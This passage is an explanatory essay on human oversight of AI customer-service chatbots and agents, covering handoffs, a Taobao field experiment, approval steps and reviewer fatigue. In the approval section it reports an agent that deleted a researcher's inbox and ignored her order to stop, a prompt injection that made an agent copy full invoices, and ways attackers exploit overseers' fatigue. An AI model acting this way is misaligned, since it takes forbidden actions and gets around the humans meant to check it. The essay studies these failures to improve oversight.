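Hiding the option to speak to a person can also make customers angrier. *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury*, an article from the Queensland University of Technology, reports that customers reacted aggressively when a company revealed the option only after its chatbot had failed. The researchers advise mentioning it early. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the consultancy Gartner (2026), 87% called access to a human agent essential when a company uses generative AI, although half said such AI makes service easier. Many customers may want to know that a person is available even if they don't intend to ask for one.

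Once the chatbot decides to transfer the customer, software chooses a queue. Microsoft's tool passes on details such as the customer's language and the last topic she raised, so a question in Spanish about returns can go to a Spanish-speaking returns worker. The choice is harder when the customer doesn't know what kind of problem she has. If $900 is missing from a bank account, a stranger may have taken it, a con artist may have persuaded the customer to send it, or a shop may have charged for goods that never came, and banks often have a different team for each.

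*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot at the British bank NatWest that asks questions to sort cases into fraud, scams and disputes. On about 3,000 simulated cases based on past phone calls, the best model improved accuracy by 30.6% over the bank's old phone menu. The improvement was 16% when the bank's own experts tested the chatbot. The paper reports only these relative gains, so a customer's chance of being sent to the wrong queue is unclear.

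A separate part of the NatWest system decides when to stop the automated chat, for example because the customer seems vulnerable. More than 90% of its handoffs were correct, and it caught more than 90% of the cases that needed one. But the bank measured these rates with a set of trigger phrases, which real customers in distress won't necessarily use. When human experts and an automatic judge separately rated whether chats were likely to frustrate customers, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both had answered yes or no by tossing a coin.

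Sometimes the chatbot needs only one answer from a worker and can continue the conversation itself. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people and AI share, calls this a "whisper". In its example, a customer with two open orders mentions cancelling only one, and the chatbot asks a worker to choose from a few options, although asking the customer would surely be simpler. If the worker doesn't answer in time, the chatbot uses a default, which should be to do nothing if money is involved.

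### Briefing the customer and the worker

Before the transfer, the chatbot should tell the customer that a person is taking over, about how long the wait will be, and whether she has to keep the chat open. The estimate should come from the queue, whether or not California's 15-minute target applies, because a plausible "two minutes" made up by a language model would be another false promise to the customer.

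The customer may not believe that the worker who takes over is human. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 human agents and over 250,000 conversations. AI suggested replies to the agents, who then answered 22% faster. But customers who had just dealt with a failed chatbot took very fast replies as a sign that they were still talking to one, and slower replies improved their mood. A company could delay replies artificially, but it would be more honest for the worker to give her name and mention the cracked kettle, which also wouldn't make customers wait longer than necessary.

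The worker also needs a briefing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what it should include at a minimum: the original request word for word, what the AI has tried, the reason for the escalation, a saved state from which the work can continue, and suggested next steps that the AI clearly labels as suggestions. In the kettle case, the worker might learn that the customer asked for $40 back, that the chatbot found her order, and that the payment system rejected the refund because the order had the wrong delivery date.

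Software can lose some of this even when it passes on the full transcript. Microsoft's tool collects details from every topic in the conversation, but if two topics use the same name for a detail, it keeps only the most recent value. Suppose the customer asks about her kettle and then about a television, and the chatbot stores both order numbers under "order number". The worker sees only the television's number and may refund the wrong item.

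Many systems summarize the chat so that the worker doesn't have to read all of it. The communications company Twilio (2026) describes a system that shows the worker an AI-written summary as soon as she selects the conversation. The system also turns off automated replies at the handoff, so the customer doesn't get conflicting answers from the chatbot and the worker.

A chatbot's summary can repeat the chatbot's mistakes. If the chatbot misread the delivery date, the summary may describe the refund request as late, and a busy worker will probably repeat the chatbot's refusal. A dishonest customer can also exploit the summary by telling the chatbot that a manager promised him $1,000, which the summary may then present as fact. The summary should separate what the company's records show from what the customer said, and link each point to the original message.

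### Fixing the problem and closing the case

A well-briefed worker still can't help if she has no more authority than the chatbot. The retailer should decide in advance what she may do that the chatbot can't, such as correcting a delivery date, accepting a late return or honouring a wrong answer the chatbot gave. If larger refunds need a second worker's agreement, that worker has to be available while the customer waits. Otherwise the customer has to wait in another queue and may have to explain everything again.

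In many experiments, the human's part is easier than it would be in a real shop. In *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce*, some participants saw a chatbot give invented information and a human agent immediately apologize and correct it. A real worker watching several chats could rarely react that quickly. An apology and a correction might also satisfy someone who only wanted information, but not the customer with the kettle, who wants her money.

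Workers can't solve every customer's problem on their own. In Zhang and Narayandas's experiment, AI suggestions helped agents respond quickly to repeat complaints but barely improved customers' mood. The complaints came from operational problems, such as recurring delivery failures, that a kinder message couldn't fix. Workers therefore need a way to report the cause to someone who can change it.

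The case should stay open until the customer has her refund or a final answer. Twilio's software closes conversations after a set period of inactivity, so if the retailer makes that period too short, a chat could close while the worker is waiting to hear from the warehouse. Cases could also get lost when shifts change. Under CHAP, the departing worker passes on each task's status, next action, obstacles and policy limits, and her colleague must accept the handoff before the tasks move. This prevents a case from leaving one person's list without appearing on another's.

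The worker may also return the customer to the chatbot, perhaps to arrange a courier for the broken kettle. The worker's decision has to go with the conversation. Otherwise, the chatbot may apply its old reasoning and tell the customer that she isn't eligible for the refund she has just received.

### The Alibaba experiment

The most detailed evidence on what happens after a handoff comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Customers normally start with a chatbot and can move to a human agent in the same chat window, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). In May 2024 Taobao introduced a more capable AI system that dealt with customers directly while a worker supervised it. The service had 38,000 gig workers for 380 million daily users. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business, gives these figures and describes the field experiment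 that followed in August.

The experiment included 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Of the workers, 302 were randomly assigned to supervise the AI on "AI-eligible" chats, those that Taobao considered suitable for it, and to handle all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the AI. Only 5.8% of the chats were AI-eligible. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, a professor at Tuck, and her co-authors compared how each group's results changed between the first two weeks of August and the next 17 days, when the AI was running. This method removes the effects of lasting differences between workers and of daily changes that affected both groups.

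The AI used the order and chat history to identify the problem, asked follow-up questions and then applied one of Taobao's standard solutions. Two monitoring algorithms, described in the study's appendix, ran alongside it. The sentiment monitor detected wording that suggested frustration or other negative emotions. The intention monitor checked whether the customer's request had changed or moved outside the categories the AI could handle. If either detected a high risk of failure, the system transferred the chat to the supervising worker. She could also take over earlier from her monitoring screen, and after any takeover she had to finish the chat herself. The appendix gives no thresholds, so it isn't clear how angry a customer had to be before the sentiment monitor reacted.

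One example in the appendix shows a handoff that worked. A customer had paid 653 yuan for an unopened package and received a refund of only 598. The customer wanted to know why the refund was too small, but the AI checked it and replied only that it had gone through successfully. When the customer asked again, a worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest.

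In AI-eligible chats, the AI made conversations 16.8% shorter but lowered customers' ratings by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. It had no clear effect on whether customers returned within seven days about the same issue. The estimated rise of 2.3 percentage points could be chance, but the data are also consistent with a rise of about five points. When the researchers analysed the results by hour instead of by day, they found a significant rise of 2.5 points. The results therefore don't show that the AI solved problems as well as people did.

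Across the whole sample, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within a week. Repeat contacts were common whoever handled the chat, so reaching a person did not guarantee a solution.

### Which handoffs worked

The researchers divided 11,069 supervised chats by how the human became involved, if at all. They matched each one with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone. The table gives the differences between the matched chats.

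| Type of escalation | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical (request beyond the AI's abilities) | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional (customer frustrated or doubtful) | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Human-initiated (worker stepped in first) | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| None (AI finished alone) | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.858 |

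The reported percentages for duration are inaccurate because the researchers measured duration on a logarithmic scale and read the results directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. After exact conversion, chats without escalation were about 48% shorter and those with emotional escalations were about 50% longer, but the ranking is the same.

Workers recovered well from technical failures. Customers waited longer but ended up about as satisfied as if a person had served them from the start. Emotional escalations went badly on every measure. Lu stresses this result in the Tuck article, but emotional escalations made up fewer than one in eleven supervised chats.

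Roughly two-thirds of the total fall in ratings appears to have come from conversations that the AI finished alone, when each group's drop is weighted by its share of the chats. Those customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so the researchers attribute their low ratings to the AI's communication style. Better handoffs wouldn't improve those ratings unless some of these customers had wanted to talk to a person.

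### Timing and effort

The researchers explain the emotional escalations partly by their timing. Technical and human-initiated escalations tended to come early, when customers were only moderately annoyed, while emotional ones came later, after several unhelpful exchanges. The researchers argue that by then workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation and tried less hard. They compare this to learned helplessness, the passivity people can develop when they believe their actions make no difference.

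To test this, they measured what workers did after taking over. A language model rated the content of the messages, and its ratings closely matched those of trained human assistants.

| After the takeover | Technical | Emotional | Human-initiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Worker's share of the whole chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
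| Chats in which the worker was proactive | 58% | 44% | 57% |

The drop in proactive help is the most persuasive evidence. Workers in emotional escalations also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, though they showed about as much empathy. The other figures are weaker evidence. A one-second delay is hardly noticeable, and Zhang and Narayandas found that slower replies can help after a chatbot has failed. The worker's share of the chat was bound to be lower in late handoffs, because the AI had already taken up more of it.

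Workers put similar effort into technical and human-initiated escalations, so the researchers suggest that timing matters more than who starts the handoff. But human-initiated chats still got ratings about half a point lower than their matches, while technical ones didn't. If both came early and workers tried equally hard, something else must explain that gap. Perhaps workers stepped in when they saw a customer becoming annoyed, while many customers in technical escalations were still content and just had a harder question.

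### What the matching can't settle

Random assignment makes the overall effects fairly trustworthy, but it didn't determine which chats escalated or why. The comparisons between escalation types therefore depend on the matching, which used the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, the customer's history and the worker's past performance. These are sensible choices, but they describe only how a chat began.

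Suppose two customers start by calmly asking the same question about a missing refund. One talks to the AI and becomes furious after five exchanges, so her chat counts as an emotional escalation. The other talks to a person throughout and may never become angry. Comparing the two chats shows how an AI chat that went wrong differs from an ordinary human one, but not how much of the damage an earlier handoff would have prevented, because some customers would have been just as furious with a person who refused them. Human-initiated escalations have a different problem, since workers may have chosen the chats they expected to save.

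Customers rated only 17% of all chats. In the matched samples, the share ranged from about 15% for human-initiated escalations to 23% for emotional ones. Unhappy customers may be more likely to leave a rating, which would make the emotional group look worse than it was. The rise in repeat contacts doesn't depend on ratings, so it is better evidence that these conversations failed more often.

A retailer could test the value of early handoffs by randomly choosing half of the customers who show mild frustration, offering them a person as soon as the software detects it, and following the usual rule for the rest. Until someone publishes such a test, offering a person early is a sensible bet, because little is lost if the customer declines.

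### Newer and contrary evidence

The Alibaba system dates from 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. *AI-Powered Customer Service in Online Retail* (2026) cites reports that an upgraded service chatbot on Taobao cut transfers to human agents by more than 20% in 2025 pilot tests. The chatbot may have solved more problems, or customers may have found it harder to reach a person. There seems to be no published field experiment of similar size on handoffs from 2026 models.

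Better models should reduce technical escalations most, because those occur when a request exceeds the AI's abilities. Workers were also best at rescuing these escalations. A company that upgrades its chatbot may therefore find that its workers get fewer handoffs but succeed in a smaller share of them, even if they are as good at their jobs as before.

The harm from AI service may also depend on what a shop sells. *AI-Powered Customer Service in Online Retail* studied 6,921 products on a Chinese platform where AI fully replaced human service. Sales fell for goods whose quality buyers can judge only by using them, but not for goods they can judge from a description. More detailed product information reduced the drop. The study measured sales, which don't depend on who leaves a rating, but it didn't examine a system with handoffs.

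A company can also avoid the handoff by keeping a person in the conversation from the start and having AI draft the replies. In early 2024, Taobao used an assistant that summarised the customer's problem and proposed a solution, and the worker decided what to send. In Zhang and Narayandas's experiment, AI suggestions helped workers reply faster and with more empathy, and new workers gained the most. But every chat then needs a worker, including the many that a chatbot could have finished alone.

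### Specialist supervisors or mixed staff

A company that lets AI talk to customers has to decide who supervises it. The company could use specialists who only monitor AI chats and take over when necessary, or staff who also handle ordinary chats from beginning to end, as the workers in the experiment did.

The researchers expect specialists to notice trouble sooner and step in more readily. But specialists could become less familiar with customers' problems and less practiced at solving them. They would also spend their days dealing with customers the AI had already annoyed. Lu asks who would want such a job, and suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for those who do it.

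In the experiment, workers who supervised the AI also did slightly better, unexpectedly, in the ordinary chats they handled without it. Those chats became 1.8% shorter and received ratings 0.091 points higher. Workers typically had about three chats open at once. When the AI was handling one of them, they switched away from their ordinary chats less often and spent about six seconds less away from each.

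That attention presumably came at the expense of the AI chats. A worker who trusts the AI with one customer can concentrate on another, but may then miss when the first starts to lose patience. The researchers acknowledge that mixed roles may delay intervention, and suggest compensating with a faster sentiment monitor. The experiment had no group of specialists, so nobody knows whether they would have stepped in sooner.

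The AI handled only 6% of chats, so a small gain in the other 94%, the ordinary chats, outweighed a large loss in those it handled, although the overall change in average ratings was small enough to be chance. If both effects stayed the same size, average ratings would begin to fall once the AI handled more than about 18% of chats. The effects would probably change, but a retailer that plans to give its chatbot half of all conversations shouldn't count on this benefit.

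Mixed work can also affect staff morale. Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, studied a meal delivery company that gave its chat agents AI-suggested replies in 2021. Agents who worked only in chat became happier, but those who also answered phone calls or emails became less happy on average, because they felt worse on days when they had to work without the AI. Supervising an AI is a different job from using its suggestions, so supervisors who do mixed work might react differently.

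A retailer could combine the two arrangements by rotating its staff. Each worker might spend two hours of a shift only supervising the chatbot and the rest handling ordinary chats. While supervising, she could watch for early signs of frustration without other customers waiting for her, and she would still see enough ordinary cases to know how to fix a wrong refund. A retailer with a small team may not be able to spare anyone for supervision alone, and would then rely more on its automatic triggers.

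## Requiring human approval before a chatbot acts

A worker who supervises several chats at once may notice a bad refund only after the money has gone. An approval step prevents this by holding the refund until a person agrees. This step is fairly easy to build, but getting people to use it well is much harder. In three experiments from 2026, participants approved between about a quarter and almost nine-tenths of the actions they should have stopped.

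### What happens during the pause

The software that carries out a chatbot's actions has to enforce the wait for human approval, because the chatbot may ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an AI agent (a program that takes actions itself to complete a task) to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

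Suppose the refund chatbot proposes to return $40 for the cracked kettle. The request should state the exact order, amount and card, and the worker's approval should cover only those details. If the chatbot then changes the card, the payment system should require a new approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) includes this among its principles for approval screens.

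The worker also needs evidence, such as the price, the delivery date, earlier refunds, the customer's photo and the rule that applies. As in a handoff summary, the screen should keep the company's records separate from what the customer has said. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution in Claude Code, a tool in which the model Claude writes and runs programs. An automatic reviewer checks Claude's riskier actions, and Anthropic removes Claude's explanations from what the reviewer reads so that Claude can't persuade it to allow something dangerous.

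The worker can then approve the refund, reject it or edit it, for example by changing $40 to $10 if only the kettle's lid is broken. The refund cap also applies to the edited amount. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both simple confirmation and a "return of control", in which a person first changes the details or adds context, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If the worker rejects the refund, she should give a reason, because otherwise the chatbot may invent one for the customer or propose the same refund again in different words.

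Each request needs a time limit and a default action if nobody answers. The retailer could give one worker 30 minutes, then pass the request to a colleague and tell the customer about the delay. Claude Code's automatic reviewer refers the session to a person after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in total, and if nobody is there to ask, the software ends the process. A refund can safely stay on hold until morning. But if a customer reports that a stranger is using her account, the chatbot should lock it at once and let a worker unlock it later.

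The log should record the chatbot's proposal, the evidence shown to the worker, who decided what and when, any edits, and what the payment system did. Without a record of the evidence, a manager can't tell whether a worker who approved a bad refund overlooked the problem or never had a chance to see it.

### Which actions should pause

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites for people, has three levels of control. It asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. The *Singapore Consensus* also describes these levels. A retailer can sort its chatbot's actions similarly, by how much each could cost and how easily staff could undo it.

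| Action | Possible loss | Can the retailer undo it? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $10 of store credit | $10 | Yes, until the customer spends it | Runs alone; staff audit a sample |
| Refund $40 | $40 | Rarely | Runs alone within the cap; staff audit a sample |
| Refund $900 | $900 | Rarely | Pauses for a worker |
| Change a delivery address | The parcel's value | Yes, until the parcel leaves | Customer confirms; a worker approves if the order is expensive |
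| Change an account's email address | The whole account | With difficulty | System verifies the customer, alerts the old address and waits a day |
| Delete an account | Credit and order history | No | Customer confirms; deletion follows two weeks later |
| Email 10,000 customers | Large | No | Pauses for a manager |

The waiting periods for email changes and deletions make these actions easier to undo without using any of a worker's time. Asking the customer to confirm an action also takes little effort and catches misunderstandings, such as a parcel going to an old address, but it doesn't stop a customer who is cheating. The refund threshold should apply to each customer's recent total, or someone could avoid the review that a $900 refund would trigger by asking for five refunds of $180.

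Reversibility alone is a poor guide to which actions need human approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed nearly a million actions by agents running on Claude and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But the company's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and by that standard almost everything a support chatbot writes is irreversible. Requiring approval for every reply would defeat the purpose of having a chatbot.

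Requiring approval only when the possible loss is large reduces the number of reviews. If the chatbot proposes 1,000 refunds a day and each review takes three minutes, reviewing them all takes 50 hours. If only 40 of the refunds exceed $200, reviewing those takes two hours. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends that a person decide when the customer is vulnerable, since even a small mistake may be serious. For example, a $40 refund could matter a great deal to a customer who has told the chatbot that she can't afford food this week.

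### Following the machine's lead

One reason approval fails is automation bias. The reviewer sees the chatbot's proposal before she has thought about the question herself, and agreeing is less work than checking. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

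In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), participants either did tasks on websites themselves or watched an AI agent do them. Those who watched could stop the agent, correct it or take over. The sites contained 16 kinds of dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that agrees to data sharing.

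People who supervised the agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone for 10 of the 16 manipulative designs, equally often for four, and less often for two. Supervisors did better with harmful default settings (80% avoided them, compared with 33% of people working alone) but worse with forced registration (25% compared with 40%). Judging by the percentages, probably only about a dozen people, or fewer, faced each design in each condition, so the individual figures are uncertain.

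The overall improvement is evidence for supervision, but it came mostly from participants' caution. They often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even if they hadn't identified the trick. They were also slightly less aware of the manipulation than people working alone, with 66% of their answers reporting no dark pattern, compared with 59%. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed the rest of the page. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent did what it did.

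A refund worker could develop the same tunnel vision. When approving a $40 refund, she may not consider that the customer asked for a replacement kettle, so the screen should show the customer's request alongside the chatbot's proposed action. However, Tang's participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order. This is encouraging for approval steps, but the participants answered only a few such requests.

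### Too many requests

People who receive many approval requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The most extensive 2026 data on this come from coding tools, not customer service chatbots. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the tool's permission requests but rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented. People may think harder about one large decision than about a series of small ones, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

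A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were bad. Anthropic therefore tested how people respond to a request they should refuse. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour was being measured. Once in each session, the software replaced a normal permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text on the screen had changed.

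The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were probably less careful than a programmer protecting months of work, because they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for making the automatic reviewer the default. In the comment *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent programmer Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

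Experienced users let a chatbot act without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's earlier analysis, from February 2026, found that people new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Over the same period, they went from interrupting Claude in 5% of its turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is a little less reassuring because the interruptions did not necessarily catch anything dangerous. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

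Some users turn off approval requests because there could be hundreds in one session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the software approved actions automatically, sometimes because the user had turned on a setting that allows everything.

Asking for human approval more often can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 difficult coding actions. In one version, the reviewer judged the first 25 requests perfectly, then her reliability fell by two percentage points with each further request until it reached 20%. When the system sent her every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent her only the riskiest 64% of actions, that figure fell to 42%, even though the system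 allowed some dangerous actions without asking her.

The result depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, and no real person took part, so 64% isn't a target for real refund desks. The simulation does show how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, she approves the malicious one 40% of the time. If it sends 26%, she still has enough attention to catch it. The same weakness helps fraudsters who flood a refund queue with requests from fake accounts.

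### Missing information

Even a careful worker will approve a bad action if the screen hides what is wrong with it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in another document cause the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but a normal approval request doesn't show the earlier step in which the agent copied the full invoices.

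A refund request such as "Return $40 to the card ending 1182" can also look harmless to the worker approving it, unless they can see that someone changed the account's password an hour ago and then added that card.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the evidence matters by having 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions about proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

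| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full history in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

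Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, but they took more than twice as long. The benefit of organising those facts is less certain. After adjustment, organising them reduced bad approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain history, but the plausible range was from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When the violation depended on several linked steps, the two fuller screens did equally badly, with 7 bad approvals out of 30 each.

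### Deciding in advance

If people tire of deciding each case, they could set rules beforehand. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background, and so resembled a shop's customers more than programmers do. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 everyday actions, such as spending money, sending messages and deleting files. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on automatic review, and the third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence.

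The group with standing rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than automatic review. The published counts imply rates of roughly 40%, 60% and 54%, respectively. Its participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. They saw fewer requests (10.9 instead of 18) but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules.

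People may have approved so much because writing the rules made them feel protected, but the experiment can't establish the reason. A retailer that writes its own refund rules should at least make them settle cases without asking a worker. "Never refund to a new card" does this and shortens the worker's queue, whereas "ask about refunds to new cards" gives the worker another decision to make.

People stopped about 60% of unwanted actions in Yan's experiment, where they had to approve each action, and 45% even with the least informative screen in Hossain's, but only 13.6% in Anthropic's. The tasks differed too much to attribute the gap to any single cause with certainty. Still, bad actions made up 39% of the requests in Yan's study and half in Hossain's, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one among many ordinary requests. Most of a retailer's refund requests are honest, so its workers are in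 a position closer to that of Anthropic's testers and would probably stop a smaller share of bad requests than Yan's and Hossain's results suggest.

### Skill and authority

Workers can also lose the knowledge they need to judge a proposal. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": as a machine does more, its operators get less practice and are less prepared when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this to AI agents and argues that overseeing them gradually weakens the skills oversight requires. A worker who has spent a year approving refunds may no longer remember how to trace a missing payment. The paper relies partly on studies of other kinds of AI use and on people's own accounts, so it is unknown how quickly this would happen at a refund desk.

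Other workers recognise a bad refund but are under pressure to approve it, like the advisers in Poland's employment offices whose managers discouraged overrides. A worker with 300 requests in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift has 90 seconds for each. If she has to write an explanation to reject a request but can approve it with a single click, her employer has given her a reason to approve it. A better screen won't help much if her bonus depends on how many requests she clears. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of the overseer's job an overlooked part of the problem.

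### Green's case against relying on overseers

The public policy scholar Ben Green thinks such failures undermine the laws that require oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies and argues that people generally can't do what the policies ask of them and that, as a result, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. A government agency can adopt a doubtful system because a human will check it, and when the system harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the human.

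A worker at the retailer who misses a fraudulent refund will probably have to explain herself, but the manager who sent her 300 requests that day may not have to. The Ford School (2025), where Green teaches, quoted him making a similar point about overseers with many cases and a tight schedule.

Green proposes moving the burden to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification democratically before the agency could adopt the system. The demand for evidence applies equally well to a shop, although a shop has no equivalent of a democratic vote and its customers can go elsewhere more easily than someone applying for benefits.

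Employers should provide training, the usual response to the first flaw, but there is little evidence that it is enough. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* (Andrews), the economist Johannes Walter says that judges have plenty of legal training, but that there is little research on what would improve their judgment of AI advice. Walter also warns of the opposite error, rejecting a sound recommendation out of distrust of the machine.

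A more promising response is to measure whether overseers catch mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test compliance with the AI Act's oversight requirements. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that workers have been trained and that a stop button exists. This is cheap, but a company could tick every box while its workers approve everything. The second is an empirical test in which workers oversee the system for a set time and testers count how many errors they detect and correctly override.

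Langer and colleagues concede that such tests need expertise in psychology and a lot of staff time, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. The company may also have to repeat the tests after each update or change of staff. The researchers suggest combining the tests with the checklist, for example by running a test when the checklist leaves doubt. A small shop could reasonably start with its most expensive refunds.

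Green and Langer agree more than they first appear to, since both want evidence that oversight works. But good test results wouldn't answer all of Green's criticism, because even effective oversight can legitimise a system that nobody should use. Suppose a hiring chatbot scores applicants for warehouse jobs on how cheerful they sound. A recruiter might catch every scoring error, but the company would still be selecting workers for a trait the job doesn't require.

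### Testing and helping the people who approve

The most direct test is to plant false refund requests in the queue, such as one for an order that the retailer has already refunded, and count how many the worker rejects. The payment system must recognise these requests and never pay them. The retailer also needs enough tests to estimate her catch rate precisely. If she catches 15 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. If she catches 150 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 69% to 81%, but at three minutes each the tests take ten hours of her time.

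The detection rate means little without the rate of wrong refusals, because a worker who rejects everything catches every planted error. The retailer should have a second person check a sample of the worker's rejections. Planted errors also make bad requests more common, which may make workers more alert than usual. Staff may resent the planted errors if they feel that management is trying to trick them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that a missed error lead to a break, a change of task or retraining, which seems wiser than a penalty.

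One remedy for automation bias is to have the worker read the customer's claim and the order history, then record her decision to pay or refuse before she sees what the chatbot proposed. An ordinary approval request can't work this way, because a request to approve a $40 refund already reveals the chatbot's answer. The retailer would have to send her cases without the chatbot's proposals, including some that the chatbot proposes to refuse. This takes longer, and the paper cites early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. It is probably worth doing for large refunds and a random sample of small ones.

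Rotation limits fatigue by moving workers to other tasks before their attention fades. The drop to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests that 50 requests in a row may already be too many, although the testers who answered that many may have differed from the others. Rotation requires more trained people, and workers lose time whenever they switch. Workers who spend part of the rotation handling refunds without the chatbot also maintain their skills, but those customers may wait longer.

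The easiest measurements to collect come from the log. A manager can see whether review times fall while approvals stay high, whether workers spend longer on complicated cases, and whether they still open the supporting evidence. These figures can reveal a problem before a planted error does. They are also a form of workplace surveillance, and workers can easily game them. A worker who knows that her manager times reviews can leave the screen open without reading it, and a target for rejections would encourage her to refuse honest customers. It would be safer to use the figures to adjust the workload, and to judge the approval step by how many planted errors the whole team catches.

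## Reviewing conversations that suggest danger

A disputed refund can wait until morning for a worker's approval, but a message about suicide or a planned attack may need a response within minutes. The decision is also harder, because someone may die if the reviewer does nothing, but reporting an innocent user to the police may seriously harm someone who only wanted to talk. In the best-documented case, OpenAI decided in 2025 not to report a ChatGPT user who later carried out a school shooting, and dozens of lawsuits now concern that decision.

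### From an automatic flag to a human reviewer

The chatbot responds first. OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) that it trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions that could help someone commit violence, while still discussing violence for historical or educational reasons. If a user seems suicidal, ChatGPT should try to calm the situation, give them details of local crisis services and encourage them to contact a professional or someone they trust. In the most serious cases, it should direct them to emergency help.

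This response is immediate because it needs no human, but it depends on the model recognising the danger. Some risks become clear only over a long conversation, or across several. OpenAI had earlier acknowledged that its model's safety performance can get worse during long interactions, as Gizmodo reported. In April, the company said it had improved ChatGPT's recognition of subtle warning signs in such interactions.

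Separate software scans conversations for signs that a user has broken the rules or may be dangerous. It includes classifiers, models that reason about the text, lists of blocked terms, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. When the software flags something, a trained reviewer considers it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The context matters because "I'm going to kill him" could be a threat, a line from a novel or a complaint about an annoying brother.

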